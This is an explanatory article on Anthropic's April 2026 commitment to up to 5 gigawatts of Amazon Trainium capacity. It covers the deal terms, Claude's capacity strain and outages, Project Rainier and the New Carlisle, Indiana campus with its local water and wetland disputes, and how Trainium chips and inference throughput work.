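# Anthropic's commitment to up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (April 2026)

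## What did Anthropic and Amazon agree in April 2026?

On 20 April 2026, Anthropic and Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on technologies from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power from its data centres. Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude language models, said it was securing up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The deal centres on Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips.

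Trainium is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, as are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI company needs accelerators for training, which makes a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Amazon originally had two lines of AI chips, and Fortune (2023) described Trainium as mainly for training and its sister chip, Inferentia, as mostly for running models. Trainium's name is now misleading because, according to Amazon, the chip handles most of the inference on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use Claude and other models. Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 are successive generations. The deal also covers Graviton, Amazon's line of general-purpose processors (CPUs). Amazon counts Graviton in cores, the units inside a CPU that each work through their own instructions.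 Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs both Trainium and Graviton.

The industry measures large AI data centres by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A count of chips would be a poor measure over ten years because newer chips do more work than older ones, and power is often hard to obtain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes power as the most important metric to follow, since it largely determines where companies can build. It also puts Seattle's average power use at about 1 GW, so 5 GW is about five times what the city uses.

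Capacity is the most power a site can draw, and actual consumption may be lower. Neither company said in April whether the 5 GW covers only the computing hardware or the whole site, including cooling. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI uses "IT power" for the hardware alone and assumes that a whole Amazon site draws about 20 percent more at peak.

### The partnership before the deal

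Anthropic became an AWS customer in 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and Amazon added Claude to Bedrock in April 2023. That September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, with $1.25 billion up front. In *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider and agreed to use Trainium and Inferentia chips "in addition to existing solutions". A second $4 billion followed on 22 November 2024 (Bloomberg, *Amazon Invests an Additional $4B in AI Firm Anthropic*, 2024), and Anthropic also named AWS its primary training partner. By then, Anthropic said, its engineers were writing low-level code that works directly with the Trainium hardware and were working with Annapurna's chip designers on later generations. In 2025 the two companies launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. When they signed the new agreement in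 April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, in that cluster and elsewhere, to train and serve Claude.

### The computing terms

Both companies published an announcement on 20 April. They agree on most points, but each has details that the other lacks.

| Term | Anthropic | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Up to 5 GW of "new capacity" | Up to 5 GW of "current and future generations" of Trainium |
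| Trainium generations | Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later ones | The same |
| Graviton | Part of the deal, no quantity | Tens of millions of cores |
| Spending | More than $100 billion over ten years | The same |
| Arrivals in 2026 | Trainium2 in the second quarter, Trainium3 at scale later, nearly 1 GW of the two by year-end | "Significant" Trainium3 capacity during the year, no figure in gigawatts |
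| Inference abroad | More in Asia and Europe, no quantity | The same |

The $100 billion covers AWS technologies in general, not only Trainium chips. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* (2026) describes it as a procurement pledge, meaning that Anthropic promised to buy that much over time rather than pay it in April. Spread evenly, it would come to a little over $10 billion a year, though neither company published a schedule. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus later gave a firmer figure, a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

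The commitment is for "up to" 5 GW, so that figure is a maximum. The announcements give no minimum that Amazon must supply and no date by which the full amount will be running. The only dated quantity is Anthropic's figure of "nearly 1GW" by the end of 2026. The Next Web credited this figure to Amazon, but it does not appear in Amazon's announcement. Amazon's announcement includes a legal notice, routine for a listed company, that Trainium capacity and delivery timing might turn out differently. The notice also lists the supply of memory chips as a risk.

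The agreement includes Trainium4, which Amazon had not released in April 2026, and an option on later generations as Amazon makes them available. A buyer signing for ten years has little choice but to include future chips, since those of 2026 will be old well before 2036. As far as the announcements show, Anthropic is not obliged to take any particular generation after Trainium4.

The expansion in Asia and Europe is for inference only, and neither company named countries or amounts. On 6 May Anthropic said it was expanding there because customers in regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing within their own region to comply with rules on where data may be stored.

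Amazon (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has committed to about 2 GW of Trainium chips starting in 2027. Anthropic's commitment is for up to two and a half times as much, and its first deliveries come earlier.

Amazon also invested a further $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and may invest up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. AWS customers were to get the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own set of developer tools, through their existing AWS accounts and bills, as an alternative to using Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic amended its announcement the next day to say the platform was still "coming soon".

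### Does the 5 GW include chips already in use?

The wording in the first row of the table matters. Anthropic called the capacity "new" in its headline and its passage on infrastructure, but wrote only "capacity" in its opening paragraph. Amazon did not call the 5 GW "new". It wrote of "current and future generations" of Trainium, and repeated that phrase in its quarterly results nine days later.

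If all 5 GW is new and Amazon delivers in full, Anthropic will have that capacity on top of whatever it keeps of the million-odd Trainium2 chips it was already using. If 5 GW is instead the total Trainium capacity Anthropic can have under the agreement, the existing chips count toward it, and the gain is 5 GW less the power they already take up. Amazon may also retire older chips over the ten years, and neither company said whether the replacements would count toward the 5 GW.

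Amazon's phrase is only weak evidence for the smaller gain, because "current" there describes generations of chip, not individual machines. A Trainium2 server that Amazon switched on in June 2026 would belong to a current generation but still be new capacity, and Anthropic expected more Trainium2 in the second quarter. So Amazon's sentence would be true on either reading. Anthropic's "new" is harder to reconcile with counting the old chips, unless Anthropic meant newly contracted capacity.

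On 6 May, Anthropic described the deal again, listing it as an agreement for up to 5 GW "which includes nearly 1 GW of new capacity by the end of 2026". This makes clear that the nearly 1 GW is new capacity, whereas the "nearly 1GW total" in Anthropic's April statement could have included chips already in use. It remains unclear whether the full 5 GW is new, because the April statement described it that way but the May one applied "new" only to the 1 GW.

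A smaller uncertainty concerns Bedrock, where Anthropic said it would "also use incremental capacity" for Claude without saying whether the 5 GW includes it. On balance, the wording suggests that the 5 GW is additional to Anthropic's existing Trainium capacity, since Anthropic described it that way twice in its own announcement. But neither announcement settles the question, so adding the two figures together requires an assumption.

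### Why Anthropic wanted more capacity

Anthropic said it made the agreement to meet demand. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic wrote that this growth strained its infrastructure, and that rising consumer use in particular had hurt reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, "especially during peak hours".

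There is outside evidence of this trouble. On 26 March Anthropic tightened Claude's session limits at busy times. According to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026), a member of Anthropic's technical staff expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, and advised them to move heavy background jobs to quieter hours. Days earlier, the company had been offering double the usual allowance outside the weekday window of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. Both measures are consistent with having enough chips for average demand but too few for peak demand.

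Claude also had frequent outages. Anthropic's incident log *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that engineers began investigating at 06:59 UTC on 27 March and still described the error rate as high more than six hours later. Jungco (2026), in *Claude AI Goes Down Again As Outages Pile Up*, reported repeated disruptions from 6 to 8 April, less than two weeks before the deal. Over the 90 days to late April, Claude's API, the interface that developers and companies build on, was available about 99.05 percent of the time, which amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) rates that level as substandard for business services. Anthropic's announcement had named only subscribers and free users as affected, so the problem was somewhat wider than the company described.

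Claude was also disrupted more often than its competitors. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of US user complaints by the network-testing firm Ookla, which counted 51 days of high disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of them, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. A day counts when complaints exceed ten times the service's own median. This probably favors the older services, because a service with a fast-growing user base will exceed that threshold more easily than one with a large and steady base. Even so, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 to two.

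How much of this came from a shortage of chips is less certain. A failed login or a fault at a cloud provider looks much the same to a user as an overloaded model. And the loudest complaint of that spring, that the coding tool Claude Code had become worse, turned out to have other causes, at least by Anthropic's account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, described three changes that the company blamed:

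- On 4 March it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to make responses faster.
- On 26 March it shipped a bug that made the model keep discarding its own earlier reasoning during a session.
- On 16 April it added an instruction that held the model to 25 words between steps, which hurt the quality of its code.

Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April, the day of the Amazon announcement. Many users suspected that the company had been quietly rationing computing power, and the lower reasoning effort does save some. But the bug used up people's allowances faster than they expected, which a company short of chips would be unlikely to choose. The complaints about quality are therefore poor evidence of a shortage. The peak-hour limits are much better evidence, because Anthropic imposed them deliberately and told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure "particularly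 at peak hours".

According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing was a "strategic misstep", and in the week before the deal OpenAI pitched its own capacity to investors as an advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, since it is a competitor and was raising money, but Anthropic conceded in its own announcement that its systems were under strain, and promised "meaningful compute" from Amazon within three months.

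Subscribers got some relief sooner, on 6 May, when Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max plans and doubled the tool's five-hour usage limits on most paid plans. It credited a new agreement with SpaceX, along with its other recent computing deals. SpaceX was to provide more than 300 megawatts within the month from a data centre of Nvidia GPUs.

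## What was Project Rainier, and what does the deal add to it?

Much of the Trainium capacity that Anthropic already had in April 2026 came from Project Rainier, a large cluster of networked chips that AWS built for it in the United States. The chips can work together on one job. Rainier's main site is a campus on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana.

### Construction and launch

Weise and Metz's *At Amazon's biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI* traces the site to early 2023, when Amazon was asking electricity companies where it could build data centers for AI. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested fields 15 miles west of South Bend, and Amazon owned the land by early 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), a timeline of each building based largely on satellite images and permits, dates the first land clearing to February 2024.

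Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024, in *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available*. It promised a cluster with hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips and more than five times the exaflops Anthropic had used to train its models of the time. An exaflop here means a billion billion calculations per second, so the comparison is between the peak speeds of two clusters. The total computation used to train a model also depends on how long the training lasts.

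Seven buildings were standing by early June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all seven were running later that month. On 29 October Amazon declared Rainier "fully operational" with nearly half a million chips, less than a year after announcing it. Construction had started in September 2024, three months before the announcement, according to DataCenterNews.

### Why the chip counts differ

In its launch article, Amazon said Project Rainier had "nearly half a million" Trainium2 chips and that it expected Claude to be running on more than a million in total by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using "over one million" Trainium2 chips. The figures seem to differ because the smaller one counts only the Rainier cluster, while the larger ones count all the Trainium2 chips Anthropic rents.

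Other sources apply the larger figure, a million chips, to Rainier itself. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) describes the cluster as growing to that size. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was already running on a million chips, all in Rainier, and that Rainier spanned Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania.

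This may not be just a reporter's mistake. Ron Diamant, the head architect of Trainium, told Albergotti that Rainier could reach 1,300 exaflops (1.3 million petaflops) and needed roughly a gigawatt. Amazon rates a Trainium2 server of 16 chips at 20.8 petaflops, or 1.3 petaflops a chip. At that rate, 1,300 exaflops would take a million chips, so Diamant seems to have had a million-chip Rainier in mind.

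The figure of half a million chips dates from autumn 2025, although Amazon repeated it in April 2026. At the launch, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that about 500,000 chips were in Indiana alone and that Anthropic had "doubled down on that order", according to Data Centre Magazine (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus, in New Carlisle, then grew from seven working buildings to sixteen by late March 2026, and that its computing power rose from the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 686,000. If the newer buildings hold the same chips as the old ones, the campus alone had slightly more than a million Trainium2 chips when the companies signed the April deal.

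That estimate is uncertain because satellite images show roofs and generators but not chips. Still, it suggests that the two counts describe mostly the same hardware at two dates, with some chips elsewhere, so adding them to get 1.5 million would be a mistake.

### From chip to campus

The servers in a data centre traditionally work independently and exchange data through external network switches, which adds delay. For Rainier, AWS used NeuronLink, its fast connection between chips, to wire four servers directly together into an UltraServer, which works as one large machine. A second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects the UltraServers within and between buildings.

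| Level | Made of | Trainium2 chips | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | 16 chips | 16 | NeuronLink |
| UltraServer | 4 servers | 64 | NeuronLink |
| Building (average) | About 1,100 UltraServers | About 70,000 | EFA |
| New Carlisle at launch | 7 buildings | Nearly 500,000 | EFA |

The per-building figures are the launch count divided by seven. Amazon overstated the number of UltraServers when it wrote that Rainier connects "tens of thousands" of them. Half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers, and even a million would make fewer than 16,000.

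To train one model on this many chips, engineers usually divide the work in two ways. A large model does not fit on one chip, so they split it across a group of chips, which have to exchange partial results many times in every training step. These exchanges need the fastest links, such as those inside an UltraServer. Engineers also make many copies of the split model and give each copy different training data. In each step, every copy calculates its own adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The copies then average their adjustments and all apply the result, so they start the next step with identical parameters.

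With this arrangement, buildings only need to exchange the adjustments, and chips can start sending some of them while still calculating the rest. But the copies have to wait for each other, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. This is one reason doubling the number of chips does not halve the training time. Amazon acknowledged in its 2024 announcement that enlarging a cluster does not by itself speed up training.

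Distance makes this harder. Light crosses a campus through optical fibre in a few millionths of a second but takes several thousandths to get from Indiana to Mississippi, and long-distance links usually carry less data. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its work with Amazon on chips, told Weise and Metz that having so much computing power in one place would let the company train a single system on it in "one big run". Amazon writes that EFA works "inside and across data centers", but that doesn't show whether Anthropic has ever trained one model across several states.

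### What Anthropic has used it for

Anthropic says it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon adds that Anthropic is using Rainier in particular for both, and to build future versions of Claude. Neither company's April announcement names a version that Anthropic trained on Rainier, so the claim is hard to check against any particular model.

According to Albergotti, most of the chips were doing inference in October 2025. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. Pausing is practical because engineers can save a half-trained model and resume from the saved copy. So Rainier, at least at launch, was far from the single giant training machine of the early descriptions. Growing daytime demand takes chips away from training, so the shortage behind the April deal probably affected Anthropic's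 research as well as its customers.

### The New Carlisle campus

The campus covers about 1,200 acres. Amazon originally agreed to 16 buildings, but by mid-2025 it was planning around 30, each larger than a football stadium. Weise and Metz put the power demand of the full site at 2.2 GW. Epoch AI expects 32 buildings and 1.9 GW for the computing hardware alone by March 2028, which is consistent with 2.2 GW once cooling and other overheads are added.

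Indiana Michigan Power, an AEP subsidiary, supplies the electricity. AEP has told regulators that large new data centres will raise the peak power it must provide in Indiana from about 2.8 GW in 2024 to more than 7 GW by around 2030. Amazon's campus accounts for about half of that increase.

Amazon promised to spend $11 billion on the first 16 buildings. Epoch AI estimates their capital cost at $34.5 billion and that of the finished campus at $72.9 billion. The gap between the two figures for the first 16 buildings probably comes largely from the chips, which Epoch AI's figure appears to include and Amazon's might not if it covers only construction.

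In return, Amazon gets large tax breaks. The Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer and environmental group, values a 50-year exemption from state sales tax at around $4 billion, and county tax breaks could save Amazon another $4 billion over 35 years. Indiana Michigan Power expected the campus to create at least 1,000 jobs. Amazon had hired nearly 1,000 people by June 2026, according to Inside INdiana Business' *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires*.

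Amazon cools the buildings mainly with outside air, which works because Trainium2 chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best and give off less heat. In hot weather it uses municipal water to cool the incoming air. Amazon says it uses no cooling water from October to March, and uses it for only a few hours on an average day from April to September. The City of South Bend's *Amazon Data Services, Inc Industrial Discharge Permit* describes the same season.

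### Local objections

Residents have complained of noise, traffic and the loss of farmland, but the longest dispute is over water. So far, it has mostly been about construction rather than cooling. Amazon has to pump groundwater out of wet soil to lay foundations and cables, a process called dewatering, and in early 2026 it asked to pump 35 million gallons a day for 546 days. AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the company withdrew 91.7 million litres, or about 24 million gallons, in the whole state in 2025, which is less than one day of the requested pumping. Cooling needs will rise as more buildings open.

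Some neighbors blame the pumping for their dry wells. WVPE reported in *State investigates nearby well failures as Amazon, GM build* (2025) that in May 2025, before any cooling had begun, Indiana was investigating failed wells and shrinking ponds near the Amazon site and a neighboring battery plant that GM and Samsung were building. One couple told the local broadcaster ABC57 that their well had lasted through the droughts of 1988 and 2012 but began to fail in December 2024, around the time construction picked up.

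The state's Department of Natural Resources disagrees. In ABC57's *Silicon Prairie*, it counted three complaints of failed household wells in spring 2025 and none afterward, and said the wells were a shallow type that fails easily and that drought was a factor. A spokeswoman added that studies had ruled out the large withdrawals as the cause, but the department did not give ABC57 the studies when asked. Alan Hamlet, a hydrologist at the University of Notre Dame, thought the drought was too mild to explain the problem alone and blamed both drought and pumping. His explanation seems more plausible while the studies remain unavailable, because the department also described groundwater levels as consistent with historic ones, which is hard to reconcile with drought as the main cause.

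Residents have some protection. Amazon and GM agreed with county agencies to take no more than 24 million gallons a day from the aquifer, according to InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025). If the state finds that a builder has dried up a well, it can halt the pumping until the builder provides another water supply or pays for a new well.

The request to pump 35 million gallons a day also raised fears of flooding, because Amazon planned to release the water into the Niespodziany Ditch, which drains low-lying farmland into the Kankakee River. *Farmers worry Amazon's next site dewatering will flood ditch* (Parrott, 2026) reports that the county drainage board postponed the request indefinitely at a March meeting attended by at least 50 residents. Amazon cannot start that pumping without the board's approval.

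Amazon says it will return more water than it uses. It is paying for more efficient irrigation above the aquifer and for a constructed wetland that filters farm drainage, though these projects do not help a neighbor whose well is dry now. Amazon expects its Indiana projects to save or clean at least 100 million gallons a year, which is several times what it withdrew in 2025 but only about three days of the pumping it requested.

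There is a separate dispute over wetlands on the site. In summer 2024, Amazon's contractor damaged nearly an acre of them without permission, though the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (IDEM) said the damage was inadvertent. A year later, the agency ordered a halt to part of the work (Raffetto 2025, *IDEM Halts Amazon Data Center Work Over Wetlands Violation*), and Amazon withdrew its first application to build over wetlands.

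Amazon's new application, for the next campus at the site, seeks to permanently fill or alter nearly 5 acres of wetland and 3,986 feet of streams. In exchange, Amazon offers to restore several acres elsewhere. At a July 2026 hearing (ABC57, *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands*), opponents argued that the state should not reward earlier damage with a permit. Amazon has argued that the wetland is small and shallow, while environmentalists argue that it is a remnant of a much larger one. Hoosier Environmental Council's *Amazon's data center on Grand Kankakee Marsh* (2026) notes that nearly a third of the property is mapped floodplain, in what was once the largest wetland in the contiguous United States. State and federal agencies had not decided on the application by early August.

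IDEM has also cited Amazon over its diesel backup generators. In June 2026 it found two generators rated at 1,600 kilowatts, though it had approved only 1,500, as well as missing paperwork and exhaust sensors that had failed on four dates. Amazon told the agency it was making corrections, and IDEM took no legal action (Parrott, 2026, *Amazon data center violates air permits in multiple ways*). The breaches are fairly minor, but Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition sees them as part of a pattern of noncompliance.

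Critics got much of what they wanted on electricity bills. Indiana Michigan Power negotiated a settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others that requires large new customers to make long-term financial commitments, so that existing customers do not pay for serving them. Ratepayer advocates celebrated the settlement (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail 'landmark' settlement with data centers, utility company*), and the state regulator approved it in February 2025 (Sailo, 2025, *IURC approves American Electric's I&M for large load tariff settlement*).

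### What the April deal changes

The most obvious change is scale. If a million-chip Rainier needs roughly a gigawatt, as Diamant said, then 5 GW is enough for about five of them, and newer chips should do more computing per watt.

Some of that capacity could go to New Carlisle, where Amazon is still building. Epoch AI expects the last 14 buildings there to hold Trainium3 chips, but it estimates that the capacity opening on the campus after March 2026 will total only about 1 GW, a fifth of the deal's maximum. Even if Anthropic's existing chips count toward the 5 GW, a finished New Carlisle would cover less than half of it. Most of the full amount would have to come from other sites, and the April announcements do not give their locations within the United States. The last 14 buildings also appear to be the ones that need the wetland permits, so even New Carlisle's share is uncertain.

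Rainier used one generation of chip, and Amazon launched it within a year of announcing it. The new agreement lasts ten years and includes Trainium3 and Trainium4, so it commits Anthropic to hardware that its engineers could not yet test at scale. Their work with Annapurna's designers gives them some influence over that hardware.

The deal also adds inference in Asia and Europe, whereas Rainier's known sites are all in the United States. A very large training run benefits from having its chips together, but answering a user's question takes a small group of chips at most. Amazon can therefore spread inference over many data centres close to customers, each smaller than the one at New Carlisle.

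This is a reason not to take Amazon's description of Rainier as a "template" too literally. Amazon used the word at the launch in 2025 and again in April 2026, both times in a promotional sentence about computing power for medicine and climate science, without saying what it intends to copy. It would most likely copy the parts that are easy to repeat: UltraServers as the basic unit, two layers of network, and rows of similar air-cooled buildings that can open a few at a time. Amazon is planning more campuses of this size, and has announced a separate $15 billion expansion in northern Indiana with 2.4 GW of capacity, slightly more than all of New Carlisle. But it is easier to repeat a design than to find a site with available power, willing local officials and dry ground, and New Carlisle lacked dry ground.

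## How do the Trainium chips work, and how good are they?

Training or running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The model's parameters fill many of these tables. To process text, a chip turns it into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the parameters in one table, adds up the products and uses the sums as input for the next table. A large model needs tens of billions of multiplications for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Annapurna's engineers designed Trainium to do this kind of arithmetic quickly and cheaply.

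### Inside a chip

A Trainium3 chip has eight identical cores. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for programmers, describes the calculating units in each core. The most important is the tensor engine, a grid of 128 by 128 small units that multiply numbers and add up the results. In this design, called a systolic array, the chip loads a block of one matrix into the grid and holds it there while the other matrix streams across. Each number in the moving matrix passes through many units, so the chip can use it many times after fetching it from memory once.

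Each of the grid's 16,384 units can do four multiplications and four additions on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second. That gives a peak speed of about 315 trillion operations a second for one core and 2.5 petaflops for the whole chip (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). Real programs run slower because the grid is often idle until data arrives.

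Each core has three other engines for work that does not suit the grid. The vector engine handles calculations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as an average. The scalar engine applies the same function to each number separately, and the GpSimd engine runs custom operations not built into the hardware.

The chip has two main kinds of memory. The larger is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 144 GB of it, in stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The cores also have their own on-chip memory, which is much faster but holds only about a five-hundredth as much. A typical calculation goes as follows:

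1. Dedicated data movers copy a block of parameters and a block of inputs from HBM into on-chip memory.
2. The tensor engine loads one block into the grid and streams the other across it.
3. The grid writes its sums into a small separate memory, called PSUM.
4. The vector and scalar engines turn the sums into inputs for the next step.
5. The data movers copy the results back to HBM or send them to another chip.

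In a well-written program, the data movers fetch the next block while the grid works on the current one.

Speed also depends on the number format. BF16, a widely used training format, takes 16 bits per number. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and Trainium3 multiplies 8-bit numbers about four times as fast, but eight bits can represent at most 256 values. To reduce the loss of precision, Trainium3 uses microscaling, which gives each group of 32 numbers a shared scale factor. An unusually large number then reduces precision only within its own group, not across the whole matrix. The grid also adds up the products at 32-bit precision to keep rounding errors from building up.

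A Trainium2 UltraServer connects its 64 chips in a 4 by 4 by 4 torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware. Each chip has direct links to six neighbors, and a message needs at most six hops to reach any other chip. The largest Trainium3 UltraServers instead connect their 144 chips through switches, an approach that Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* traces to Nvidia.

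### How it differs from a GPU and a TPU

Nvidia's GPUs, originally built to draw graphics, run thousands of small threads, each handling a few numbers. The hardware selects which threads to run from moment to moment, which makes the chip flexible but uses circuitry and power. A Trainium chip has a few large engines that work on whole blocks of numbers, called tiles, and the software sets in advance where each tile goes. The hardware can therefore be simpler, but programmers have more work to do.

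The difference has narrowed as GPUs have become more like AI accelerators. *AWS Challenger*, SemiAnalysis's study of Trainium3 (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), lists what Nvidia has added since 2017: matrix units in its Volta generation, hardware for moving tiles in Hopper, and a dedicated memory for accumulating results in Blackwell. Trainium used tiles as its basic unit from the beginning.

Trainium more closely resembles Google's TPU, which also has systolic arrays, separate vector units and software-managed on-chip memory. Google also wires its chips into a torus. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, recall that SemiAnalysis nicknamed Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's range of cheap own-brand goods. They link to Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, whose subtitle instead compares Trainium3 with Nvidia's GB200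 rack. Both comparisons are fair, because the chip's internals resemble a TPU's and the newer UltraServers resemble Nvidia's racks.

### Three generations

The April agreement names three generations of Trainium, and Amazon is shipping two of them. The figures below for Trainium2 and Trainium3 are mostly from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Most of the Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's specifications multiplied by the factors in EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). They are Amazon's targets for a chip it has not released.

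| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Shipping since December 2024 | Shipping since December 2025 | Announced for the second half of 2027 |
| 16-bit speed (BF16) | 0.67 petaflops | 0.67 petaflops | Not stated |
| 8-bit speed (FP8) | 1.30 petaflops | 2.52 petaflops | About 7.6 petaflops (2025 target) |
| 4-bit speed (FP4) | Not supported | 2.52 petaflops | About 25 petaflops, if "10 times" means 4-bit |
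| Memory (HBM) | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB per second | 4.9 TB per second | About 24.5 TB per second |
| Chips per UltraServer | 64 | Up to 144 | Not stated |
| Power per chip | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 3 nm | Not stated |

Amazon's headline figures make Trainium3 look like a bigger improvement than it was. *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) promised up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer. More than half of that gain comes from putting 144 chips in each server instead of 64. Each Trainium3 chip is a little less than twice as fast as a Trainium2 chip on 8-bit numbers.

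Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2 at 16-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware interprets this as Amazon's bet that customers will move both training and inference to 8-bit formats and keep 16- and 32-bit formats for the steps that need precision. A customer who still trains mainly in BF16, a 16-bit format, would benefit from Trainium3's larger and faster memory but would not get faster arithmetic.

Amazon also advertised Trainium3 as four times as energy-efficient as Trainium2. If that means peak 8-bit speed per watt, a Trainium3 chip would draw about half the power of a Trainium2, which seems unlikely for a chip with more memory and faster links. Amazon may have measured a particular workload instead. The contract counts capacity in gigawatts, so efficiency determines how much computing Anthropic gets from each gigawatt.

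In December 2025 Amazon was aiming for Trainium4 to have at least six times Trainium3's speed on 4-bit numbers, three times its speed on 8-bit numbers and four times its memory bandwidth, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. A year later Amazon had raised the targets to ten times the computing performance and five times the bandwidth. The tenfold figure probably refers to 4-bit numbers. If so, it is less impressive than it sounds, because Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, and Trainium4 can gain a factor of two simply by having grid units that take advantage of the shorter format.

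### Why memory speed matters as much as arithmetic

A model answers a user in two phases that place different demands on the chip. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. It can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter for all of them, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the parameters from HBM again for every token, because the on-chip memory is far too small to hold them.

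Take a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token and stores each parameter in one byte. To write one token, the hardware must read 50 GB. At Trainium3's bandwidth, the most a single chip could write for one user is:

4,900 GB per second ÷ 50 GB per token = 98 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes much less time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 100 billion operations, which Trainium3 can do in about 0.04 milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes about 10 milliseconds, so the grid would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Faster arithmetic would not help this user, but doubling the bandwidth would double the speed. By the same calculation, a Trainium2 chip could generate at most 58 tokens a second, and a Trainium4 chip 490 if it meets Amazon's target. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would double all three figures.

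Speed matters for coding agents even at 98 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. An agent may write many thousands of tokens before it finishes a task, and its user has to wait for all of them.

Serving one user at a time would be very wasteful, so providers serve many at once. The chip reads a block of parameters and uses it to write one token in each of many conversations. If it only had to read parameters, it could serve about 250 people at the full 98 tokens a second each before arithmetic became the limit. But for every new token, the chip also has to reread the KV cache, the data it keeps on the earlier tokens of that conversation. Conversations mostly cannot share this data. The table below assumes 1 GB of it per user, though the real amount depends on the model and the length of the conversation.

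| Users at once | GB read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51 | 96 | 96 |
| 10 | 60 | 82 | 817 |
| 50 | 100 | 49 | 2,450 |
| 94 | 144 | 34 | 3,200 |

At 94 users the chip's memory is full. The chip then generates 33 times as many tokens per second as it did for one user, so each token costs about a thirty-third as much, but each user gets only about a third of the speed. Every provider has to choose how to trade price against speed. With Trainium4's announced memory, one chip could hold 238 such conversations and give each 85 tokens a second, for a total of about 20,000. That is more than six times Trainium3's maximum, mostly because of the higher bandwidth.

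Many large models are harder to serve than this example suggests, because they are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, is one. Xie and colleagues report that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. For a single user, the hardware only reads those 55 billion. When it serves many users, their tokens need different experts, so it reads most of the model. At one byte per parameter, Ergo would also need at least eight Trainium3 chips just to fit in memory. Providers therefore spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, which requires fast links between the chips.

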